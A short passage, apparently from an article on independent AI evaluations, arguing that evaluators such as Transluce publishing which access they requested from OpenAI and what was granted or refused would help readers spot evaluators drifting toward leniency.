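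Even then, drift would be hard to recognise, because a milder report might mean that the company had improved. Transluce has promised to publish which additional access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. If every evaluator did the same, readers could see whether an evaluator had stopped asking for things the company used to refuse, which might show up well before any change in its conclusions.
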